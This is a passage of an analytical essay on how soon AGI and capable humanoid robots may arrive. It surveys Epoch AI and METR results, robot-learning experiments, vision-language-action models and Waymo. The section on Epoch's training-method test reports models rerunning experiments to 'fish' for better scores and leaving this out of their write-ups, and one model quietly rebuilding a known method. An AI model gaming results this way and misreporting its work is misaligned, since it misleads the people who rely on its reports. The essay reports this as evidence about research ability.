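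Until recently Patel made this argument himself. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he pointed out that AI companies were paying for an industry of practice environments, each used to teach models a skill such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. If a system that learned like a person were close, nobody would need to train it on Excel in advance, because it could learn Excel on the job. This is suggestive, but companies might pay for the training anyway to have a product to sell in the meantime.

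Epoch AI built a benchmark around a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded in July that they struggle to learn from experience. A board game gives clearer feedback than most jobs, so the result is not encouraging for office work.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he still thinks the problem is real. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's work. But he notes that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything. If AI that is good only at AI research made that much progress in one year, the resulting systems could be general enough to learn as people do. Kokotajlo likewise expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to "melt away relatively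 quickly" once AI does the research. Paul Christiano argues in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that an AI trained entirely inside a data center could still outmatch people, so months of experience in real workplaces may be unnecessary.

The first two replies concede that AI cannot yet learn on the job but assume that automated researchers will solve this problem. On that assumption, the wait for AGI depends mostly on how soon AI can do research without people.

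### Whether AI can invent a training method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a direct test of this, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch asked two models to come up with a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments, interpret the results and try again.

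OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, but not well. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO made over a strong existing baseline. But the method slowed training, and some of the gain came from outside the rules of the task. Accounting for both reduced the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a method that brought no improvement.

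Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. They acknowledged in their logs that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. A company that used these models as researchers would have needed people to check everything, which would have removed much of the benefit of using them.

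Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. It searched the code it had been given for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result, and Fable 5 did not match it either when Epoch gave it the paper. This is perhaps the most surprising finding, because it means the models had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one.

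The test also compares the models with a human success, SDPO, which worked well enough to publish. Most attempts by human researchers don't get that far. To know how far behind AI is, we would need to know how often a human team with 3,000 chip-hours finds something equally good. One task is very little evidence. Epoch also stresses that the models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

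AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found a similar weakness by another method. Researchers gave agents two questions from human research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had done the original research rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases make a small sample, and judges who had already answered the questions themselves may have been hard to please. Still, a rejected paper and an inflated score both suggest that the agents are bad at telling whether they have found anything.

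The main reply, which Patel gives in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is that AI companies want methods that work and care little about theory, so persistence and wide reading could take an AI a long way. He cites a researcher friend who thinks someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed. He also notes that AI solved a famous mathematical problem in 88 hours without being able to pose deep questions of its own.

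Epoch's test is a problem for this argument because the models failed even though it rewarded the kind of measurable improvement Patel has in mind. The better reply is that the models are improving fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, supports this and also concludes that such abilities are becoming harder to measure. A poor result from mid-2026 models is decent evidence against full automation of research in 2026, weaker evidence against it in 2028 and almost none against it in 2034. The result also doesn't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, since AI can speed up research a lot while people still choose the projects and check the results.

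### Tasks with no quick check

One of the main reasons to expect a delay is still that progress has spread slowly from proofs and programs, which are easy to mark, to work that is harder to mark. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, goes further. She argues that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that is hard to cheat, and that turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work of building AGI. The reruns in Epoch's test illustrate her concern, because the models found a way to raise the score without improving the method.

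Patel replies that good measures of general ability already exist or are easy to imagine. They include how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for narrow problems have spread widely. Researchers built the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

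He takes a similar view of training data, which critics expect will require experts in every field. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text, and AI researchers can make both improvements without knowing law or medicine. This is a good answer for initial training but less convincing for the later stage, in which a model learns to do particular jobs, because filtering text does not help anyone judge whether a negotiation went well.

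### Experiments and computing power

Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about what happens when AI researchers become plentiful but chips do not. Kokotajlo thinks a *software-only singularity* is more likely than not within about three years. In this scenario, AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of computing power more efficiently, which makes it better at finding further improvements, and the cycle repeats many times. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the same period.

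A simplified calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose that every doubling in efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and that the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 4.5 months, because twice as many researchers are working on it, and the third takes about 3.4, so progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third 13.5, and the feedback loop fades.

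The work may quickly get harder. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the one before and estimate that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The calculation above also leaves out experiments. A thousand AI researchers with a thousand ideas still have to share the chips needed to test them, so the loop can fail even if ideas come easily. Alexander says a worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, could slow progress more than he had thought.

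Those who expect AGI soon can reply that METR found Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. So far, a shortage of chips has not cancelled out the help from AI. But Anthropic's progress doubled in speed while the company was still adding chips, whereas the singularity needs many further rounds of improvement without more chips. Alexander seems about right that nobody knows how progress behaves when talent far exceeds computing power, and that it could either stall or shoot upwards.

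Erdil could be right about the feedback loop even if computing power keeps growing, as it probably will. AI could then keep improving at about its present rate, with people still doing part of the research. Erdil's median of 2040 already assumes that the loop will probably not take off in the next three years. Someone who finds the argument about computing power convincing therefore has a reason to expect AGI a few years after 2036, but would need another reason to expect it as late as the panel does.

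## The view that general AI comes first and robots follow quickly

People who expect AGI soon often expect capable humanoids to follow within a few years, because an AI that can do research without people could do robotics research too. On this view, when capable humanoids arrive depends mostly on when AGI does.

The argument is that the number of engineers limits progress in robotics today, and a company with AGI could add hundreds of thousands of AI researchers working around the clock. They would write better control software, build more accurate simulators, produce training data and redesign motors and hands. In the meantime, AI would direct human workers, who already have the necessary dexterity, as they built laboratories and production lines. Car factories would switch to making robots, which is quicker than building new factories. Once the robots were good enough to work in those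 factories, each batch would help to build the next.

Research must first produce a capable humanoid, and then factories must build millions of them. Most published numbers are about manufacturing, while most experiments so far have dealt with the research stage.

### How short a lag

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, has one of the shortest lags between AGI and mass-produced robots. A fictional company announces AGI in July 2027 and by December has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. During 2028 America and China set up special economic zones for new factories. The AI plans the work and manages people who have lost their jobs, giving them detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, 17 months after AGI and 12 after superintelligence.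 That figure covers many kinds of robot, so the number of humanoids would be smaller.

The scenario gets this speed by converting existing factories. Its model is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. AI 2027 assumes that a million superintelligences could do this about five times as fast, which the forecasters call a reasonable guess, though they say they are very uncertain. If the switch takes all of 2028 in the scenario, it would take until the end of 2032 at the wartime pace, still within the ten-year window. Building new factories would be harder, since Epoch AI estimates that construction usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

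The robots also have to multiply quickly. The scenario's notes defend this with an estimate based on a car factory in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The factory has about 1.6 times the floor area of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons, so it probably weighs less than 600,000 tons and would produce its own weight in cars in under five months. But a car factory assembles parts from other factories, which use steel and glass made in still others, and all of these would also have to double for the robot economy to double.

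Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, estimates that an economy with free labour could copy itself about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He bases the estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and discusses it in *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), an interview published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Someone who reposted the interview objects that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection seems right, because the estimate assumes robots that can already do the work and leaves out the time it takes to invent them.

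Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the case in a 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, and Davidson has since discussed it with Will MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* In this account, AI first directs human labour, then machines reproduce themselves without human workers, and finally manufacturers build things with atomic precision. The first phase needs no robots. An AI that could only talk might be enough to start it, so factories could begin to multiply before anyone had built a capable humanoid.

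Carl Shulman, another researcher, is well known for the argument about converting car factories. Todd applies the same argument in *How quickly could robots scale up?* and finds that production could reach a billion robots within five years, though it could also take much longer. The five years begin when robots become capable enough, not when AGI arrives, and Todd thought robots were nowhere near that point. Todd also estimates that running a robot's mind would cost about $10 an hour at the price of OpenAI's o1, then the company's most expensive model, so even a fairly expensive AI need not make a robot unaffordable.

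The main revision in 2026 is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation rather than a forecast. In this scenario America and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have come in 2030, two to three years later than in *AI 2027*. Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Employment that low would probably require robots to do most of the physical work. A footnote adds that governments negotiate severe limits on robot production. So robots seem to arrive in large numbers years before superintelligence, even though a treaty restricts their production.

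| Account | When the clock starts | What follows | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | AGI, July 2027 | A million robots a month after 17 months | Makes the build-up this fast |
| AI 2040 | No single starting point | Mass automation by the mid-2030s | Superintelligence not needed |
| Binder | Labour is free | Economy doubles about once a year | Assumed, along with capable robots |
| Davidson and MacAskill | AI can direct human workers | Factories multiply, then machines copy themselves | Needed at the start, before robots are |
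| Todd | Robots are capable enough | Up to a billion robots within five years | Not needed, but could bring the start forward |

None of these arguments assumes or implies that capable humanoids need AGI. AGI, or something close to it, is necessary for AI to manage a whole industrial workforce and, in AI 2027, for production to reach a million robots a month so soon. It would also speed up the development of the humanoids themselves. Someone who doubts that AGI is near therefore has a reason to doubt that robot numbers will grow so quickly.

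### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic gave eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, a day to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. It randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team that had only the internet (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Both teams first drove their robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to it, get data from its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers), and write a program to steer it. Finally, the robot had to find the ball and bring it back by itself.

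The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and had still not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. But the team without Claude was faster at writing a steering program and at tracking the robot's position, partly because the Claude team wrote about nine times as much code and was distracted by side projects. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

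Two teams are far too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic's staff also use Claude every day, so losing it probably slowed them down more than it would slow people who had never had it. Still, the result is some evidence that AI could direct human workers, because AI made beginners much faster at an unfamiliar technical job. But that job was mostly programming, which is different from building a production line.

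The follow-up, also titled *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), showed a much larger change. Claude Opus 4.7 operated the robot alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Ten months earlier, the best Claude model had got stuck connecting to the robot. Anthropic had made no concerted effort in between to improve its models' robotics skills.

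Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot into position behind the ball but then controlled it poorly, whereas people using a controller had learned to nudge the ball home and correct their mistakes. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked. The robot came already able to walk, so neither experiment tested whether AI can work out how a robot should move its legs.

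Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Claude plays robotics*. They gave several models four hours and a graphics chip to train controllers for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid. They also let the models write control programs or command the joints directly. The better models could get the four-legged robot to stand. No model got the humanoid off the floor by any of these methods, though newer models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright. These experiments suggest that AI has sped up the programming around a robot far more than the control of its body.

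### AI agents as robotics researchers

Other groups have gone further and handed AI the research itself. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) set coding agents to work on real two-armed robots. For each task, people first helped the agents build a routine to reset the objects after each attempt and a test of whether the attempt had succeeded. After that, the agents worked alone, reading papers, choosing a learning method, rewriting the training code, running it on the robot and studying the recordings to see what had gone wrong.

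The agents reached a 99% success rate on jobs such as putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. They reached that rate faster on the pin task than a leading method that relies on human help during training. A robot could retry up to eight times and still count as successful, so the 99% is less impressive than it sounds. But engineers did only the preparation here, whereas they used to do nearly all of this work.

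An agent can do similar work without a physical robot. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent used four graphics chips to run experiments on four-legged walking in a simulator. It also had to deal with broken start-up code. However, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the agent as working within waves of research that humans directed.

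The most careful test so far, *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models 330 simulated tasks and five real ones. On the real robots, an agent had up to 12 hours to practise each task, such as stacking blocks or setting a cup upright, and write a program to do it. An operator then laid out ten new scenes to test the program. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 70%, GPT-6 Astra's 41% and Claude Opus 5's 36%. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% when it chose every movement itself instead of running a finished program, though that test had only five scenes per task. These attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 for a finished program.

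GPT-6 Astra's live score suggests that engineers may not have to develop a model for each type of robot. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that if general language models can control robots competently, they could use any robot with an internet connection as a tool, and robot abilities may start improving rapidly sooner than people expect. For now this works only with robots that can wait between commands. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the language models they tested managed one every few seconds. A humanoid would need a separate, faster controller to stay balanced.

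This help all comes from AI that falls well short of AGI. Some of the research that proponents expect after AGI is therefore likely to happen before it, which would shorten the lag and might even reverse the order. But the agents in these experiments wrote software for existing robots and did not design new hardware, a distinction Anthropic also makes in its first report on Project Fetch. For motors and hands, the argument still rests mostly on an analogy with software.

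### Whether physical experiments can keep up

The obvious objection is that robots work at the speed of the physical world. An AI that can read a paper in seconds still can't make a cup fall faster or glue dry sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how sceptics combine limits on AI research with limits on automation, such as regulation and factory construction times, and predict a gradual process lasting decades. Even AI 2027 includes a similar limit for software. Its 300,000 superhuman researchers, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, improve algorithms only about 50 times as fast as before because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

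Suppose, for illustration, that a capable humanoid needs ten more years of ordinary research, five spent thinking and programming and five spent running robots. If AI did the thinking and programming 20 times as fast, the total would fall to five and a quarter years. Even infinitely fast AI could not reduce it below five. A lag of two or three years is possible only if the work with robots speeds up too.

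The simplest answer is to run more robots at once, and tests on real hardware directly support this. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, each with its own agent, the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into place fell from about five hours to two. The time needed to learn to insert pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. So eight times as many robots made the research a little over twice as fast. In the example, a speed-up of 2.5 would cut the physical half from five years to two, and the total to two and a quarter years.

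Larger fleets would probably help further, but with diminishing returns. If the pattern for the T-shaped block continued, a tenfold speed-up would take nearly 200 robots. They would cost about $4 million at the NEO home robot's price of $20,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. This is a crude extrapolation from one small task. The larger fleet also used disproportionately more AI computing, and each robot spent more time idle while the agents read one another's work. Some tests would be slow with any number of robots, because finding out whether a hand survives a year of use may require using it for a year.

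Simulation could bring much larger gains, but the evidence is mixed. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the scoring rules for training a robot, runs thousands of simulated attempts a minute. But what works in a simulator may not work outside it. All three coding agents in the ENPIRE study learned to push the T-shaped block in simulation, but two then failed with a real one, where friction and the robot's own movements were less predictable. Performance can also drop when the simulator changes. Wang and colleagues report that Opus 5's programs succeeded 88% of the time on tasks it had practised, with the objects in new positions, but only 29% of the time on new tasks in an unfamiliar simulator.

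A proponent can plausibly reply that AGI would build better simulators. In a project called SimEX, a coding agent already builds a simulator and corrects it as it goes. But Wang's team found it hard to build an accurate simulated copy of a robot hand. For learning to type on a number pad, practising with the real hand was easier, and an AI agent learned to do it in two and a half hours.

AI could also learn more from each attempt, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Agents in the SEAR experiments could save code and notes for later tasks, which raised their success rate by about 8 to 10 percentage points. Material saved by one model could also help another. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% with no saved material, 42% with its own and 61% with Opus 5's. The ENPIRE agents' notes on inserting pins also helped with inserting graphics chips into a circuit board.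 A thousand robots could presumably share lessons this way much faster than human trainees can.

The agents could share their mistakes just as fast. One Opus 5 agent used only 16 attempts to write a test of whether it had put an object in the right place. The test later reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. The agent saved its conclusion as a fact, and every later session relied on it. Practice on the real robots was similarly misleading. Six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten of the operator's scenes. The agents had set up their own practice and had seldom made it difficult.

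These are errors of judgement and have little to do with physical limits such as friction or motor speed. Models in Epoch AI's test of AI research failed in a similar way, as they also had trouble telling a real improvement from a lucky one. An AGI that matched skilled researchers would presumably check its tests and practise on harder cases. The errors are therefore a good reason to expect slow progress from today's agents, but a weaker reason to expect robots to lag far behind AGI.

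## The view that useful humanoids need no AGI

Many roboticists do not plan to wait for AGI. They expect robots to learn tasks such as loading a dishwasher or stocking a shelf from good data and a lot of practice. *Myth* (2026), from RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological change, gives the simplest version of the argument. Work consists of tasks, and a machine only has to be good at the tasks. AGI would speed things up, but robots don't need it to get started. Where a robot's own AI isn't good enough yet, a person can control the robot from a distance (teleoperation), and the AI can learn from the recordings.

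One of RethinkX's examples is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes far better than people can but does nothing else. It is good evidence that a narrow skill doesn't need AGI. But a capable humanoid has to do most ordinary manual work in places it has never seen, and nobody can build a separate AI for every chore in every home. The argument therefore works only if training on robot data produces skills that carry over to new tasks and new homes. Figure, Unitree, Nvidia and others are trying to achieve this with vision-language-action models (VLAs), according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*.

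### How a vision-language-action model works

A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text and pictures and can, for example, describe a photograph. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs an instruction and the camera images with the movements the robot made. The trained network takes in images and an instruction and outputs motor commands.

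Google announced the first vision-language-action model (VLA), RT-2, in July 2023. Its robot training data came from workers who teleoperated 13 robots in three test kitchens for 17 months, performing more than 130,000 tasks such as opening drawers and putting things in them (Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). RT-2 output a few numbers giving the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. In one test, the robot moved a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift. She appeared nowhere in the robot data, which had taught the network how to move cans, but the network had learned her face from the internet.

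RT-2 was also jerky. Its smallest version produced about five commands a second, and a robot ideally gets about 50. Physical Intelligence, a startup that five members of the RT-2 team helped found, solved most of this problem by having its models generate a sequence of commands at once. Its first model, π0, takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

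*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version. About 4 billion of its 5 billion parameters come from Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google gives away. Another 860 million belong to an "action expert", which turns Gemma's internal activity into movement. The model receives images from up to four cameras, the task (such as peeling vegetables) and the next step (such as picking up the peeler). It then generates 50 commands, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new sequence based on fresh images. About every four seconds, a separate image generator can also draw what the scene should look like soon, because a picture shows how to grip a fridge handle better than words do.

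A robot that learns from clumsy recordings usually becomes clumsy. To avoid this, Physical Intelligence labeled each recording with its speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5, so the model could learn from failures as well as successes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes. The model roughly matched earlier ones that the company had tuned separately for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It also folded a T-shirt about as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts, using a pair of robot arms that had never done laundry in training.

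The company ran these tests itself, but folding laundry with unfamiliar arms is the kind of transfer the argument depends on. The results with new appliances are weaker. The robot needed a person to talk it through toasting a bagel, a task that was not in its training data.

Epoch AI lists robot foundation models other than VLAs, including 1X's, which derives movements from a video generator, and Skild AI's, which learns from simulations of many kinds of robot.

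### What robots borrow from general AI

π0.7 is mostly a general AI model with robot training added. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel was struck that robotics and chatbots even share the same weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, replied that recent AI mainly gives robots prior knowledge about the world. Robots that don't need AGI may therefore still need general AI models, and improvements in those models should make the robots better.

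This could happen without anyone collecting more robot data. VLAs have to be small to react quickly, and the largest in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions. *Understanding Robots* points out that small networks are worse at planning ahead and coping with new settings. If Google releases a better small model, robot makers can build on it.

General models have also started to control robots directly. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated test by Nvidia with no robot-specific training, while the best specialized model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%. It also reports that OpenAI has broken up its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its work on general models. But each of Astra's successes cost about $36. A cheaper way of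 running it scored 66.3% at about $2 per success, but took almost 19 seconds per decision, while specialized models take milliseconds. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thinks robots will still need small models that run on board without a constant internet connection.

Some evidence, however, suggests that robot data itself produces general skills. In August 2026 the startup Generalist showed a model that could learn a task from a single human demonstration. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl it was supposed to put a block in, the robot removed the paper without being told to. Pete Florence, who runs Generalist and sells this approach, told Understanding Robots that people had worried that all the generalization came from the language model, and that these results were "washing away" the concern. In an outside test, Claude Opus 5, a general model, also solved the puzzle, though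 it took seven minutes instead of seven seconds.

If general-purpose AI stopped improving tomorrow, robot companies would still have Gemma and could keep collecting data, so their robots would probably keep improving, but more slowly. Someone who expects AI progress to stall therefore has reason to expect useful humanoids somewhat later, even if they don't think robots need AGI.

### Levine's forecast of 2030

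In September 2025 Patel asked Levine when a robot would be able to run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine at first said only that it would probably take less than ten years. When Patel pressed him for a narrower estimate, he said "five is a good median", which means 2030. His standard is demanding, since the owner says only once that dinner is at six and laundry is on Saturdays, and the robot then does the work for six months or a year.

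Levine's forecast is narrower than people often suggest when they quote it. Patel suggested that such a robot could do most blue-collar work, but Levine declined to estimate how much physical work robots would do by then. He also wasn't forecasting humanoids in particular. He expects robots to come in many shapes, and compares them to cars and bulldozers rather than "mechanical people". He has a commercial interest as well, since his company, Physical Intelligence, sells access to models that customers adapt to their own robots with their own data (Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026)).

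Levine argues that robots can improve through use. Once a robot does one narrow job well enough to be useful, it collects data while it works. The data improves the model, and people then trust the robot with a bigger job, so a robot that makes coffee might eventually run the coffee shop. Levine estimated in 2025 that his company had 10 to 100 times less data than developers use to train models on text and images, and nobody knows how much a housekeeper robot needs. He therefore cares more about when this cycle starts than about when the robot is finished, and he hoped it would start within a year or two.

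Patel objected that millions of people already use chatbots, which have not learned every job that way. Levine replied that mistakes are easier to notice in physical work. A chatbot's wrong answer may go unnoticed, but anyone can see a badly folded T-shirt, and the robot can fold it again. This is reasonable as long as a person is watching, but a robot on its own can miss its mistakes, as happened in the SEAR experiments.

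The best evidence for the flywheel is an experiment in the π0.7 paper. Ai and colleagues trained a version of the model without the recordings of earlier models' attempts, and it did worse on every task they compared, mainly because it got less done per hour. Robots can therefore learn from other robots' work, at least when people score the attempts. The company opened its service to customers in October 2026, so Levine's hope for an early start looks about right. But a real flywheel also requires lessons from one customer's robots to improve the model every customer uses.

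Some companies are trying to get the data without waiting for robots to be put to work. Figure pays people to film themselves doing everyday jobs, and in four months it collected more than 16 million clips from 108 countries, according to 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗* (2026). Videos of people are much cheaper than robot recordings, but they do not show what a robot's hands would have done or how the robot might have recovered from a mistake.

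### Dates from robot makers and forecasters

In 2026, the founders of two large Chinese humanoid makers predicted when a breakthrough they compare to ChatGPT would come. Yao Maoqing of AgiBot, the top seller of humanoids, expects it in three to five years (Ang (2026), in *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years*). Wang Xingxing of Unitree expects it in two to three years at best and five or even ten at worst. Baptista, Park and Chen also report, in *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, that the founder of a third company, Galbot, expects it by 2028. Forecasters on Metaculus instead answer a question about price, in *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

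| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When | What has to happen | What the forecaster sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | September 2025 | 2030 (median) | A robot runs a house as well as a housekeeper | AI models for robots |
| Yao, AgiBot | September 2026 | 2029–2031 | Robots do common everyday tasks with 80–90% success | Humanoids |
| Wang, Unitree | August 2026 | 2028–2036 | A robot does about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar home on spoken or typed instructions | Humanoids and robot dogs, mostly to universities and research institutes |
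| Metaculus | July 2026 | 74% chance before 2030 | A general-purpose robot that can learn tasks from video is on sale for under $20,000 | No robots |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | August 2032 (median) | Somebody develops a reliable, general household robot | No robots |

Neither founder is forecasting a capable humanoid. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time and does 20 chores a day will fail at four of them, so somebody has to stay nearby. The comparison with ChatGPT also suggests a further wait, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and four years later most office work still needs people. If robots took as long to get from their ChatGPT moment to unsupervised work, they would reach it no earlier than 2032 at the fast end of Wang's range and no earlier than 2040 at the slow end.

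*CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Wang's latest forecast with a shorter one from 2025, when he expected the breakthrough within five years. But Wang has also changed the milestone. In 2025 the robot only had to hand a bottle of water to someone sitting in a crowd in an unfamiliar place (Yicai's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025)). The new milestone, doing 80% of the tasks in a stranger's home, is much harder, so he may not have become more pessimistic. The new forecast is a little more believable because he gave it the day after Unitree's shares began trading, when a shorter one would have pleased investors.

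Wang's date also depends partly on progress in general AI. He expects humanoids to develop rapidly over the next decade partly because he expects language models to learn to improve themselves. A delay in that self-improvement might delay the humanoids too.

The headline conditions of the Metaculus question about price cover how a robot learns and what it costs, so a robot could meet them and still fail at half its chores. The forecast has risen from 45% in October 2025, and one reason forecasters give is that many robots already cost less than $20,000. The question about a household robot is closer to what most people want to know. Its 53 forecasters gave a range of April 2029 to June 2038, but the forecast is more than a year old.

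### The precedent of driverless taxis

Driving in a city is a hard physical task, and machines now do it commercially without AGI. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American markets, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for each city, reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

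The cars still need some human help. When the software cannot resolve a situation, such as a blocked street, it sends a query to remote staff, who answer or suggest a path while the car does the driving. Rare situations also still cause trouble. In November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The state banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere (Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026)). Humanoids could likewise be useful, and even profitable, for years before they fully met the "unsupervised" condition.

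Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent on timing. A roboticist who designed a challenge for humanoids said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024. If household robots also took 15 years, counting from RT-2 in 2023, they would arrive in 2038. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away, which means 2032 or later.

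Levine gives three reasons to expect a shorter wait. Computers are much better at recognizing what they see than they were in 2009. Models also have some common sense, so they can work out what a "slippery floor" sign implies without the robot falling first. And mistakes do less harm than they do on the road. Parents let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, but not learn to drive alone. Similarly, a robot can break a plate, learn from it and carry on.

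The first two reasons are strong. The third depends on the job, because homes also contain stoves, stairs and toddlers, and a humanoid that loses power falls over. General AI models also still break dishes. In a simulated test by the firm Artificial Analysis, seven of nine did so at least once after being told the dish was fragile (Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

Driving is also a single task, and a car has little more to control than its steering and speed. Waymo's cars are strong evidence that a machine can do a difficult physical job without AGI, but much weaker evidence that a robot could do hundreds of jobs with its hands without it.

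### Whether AGI needs a body first

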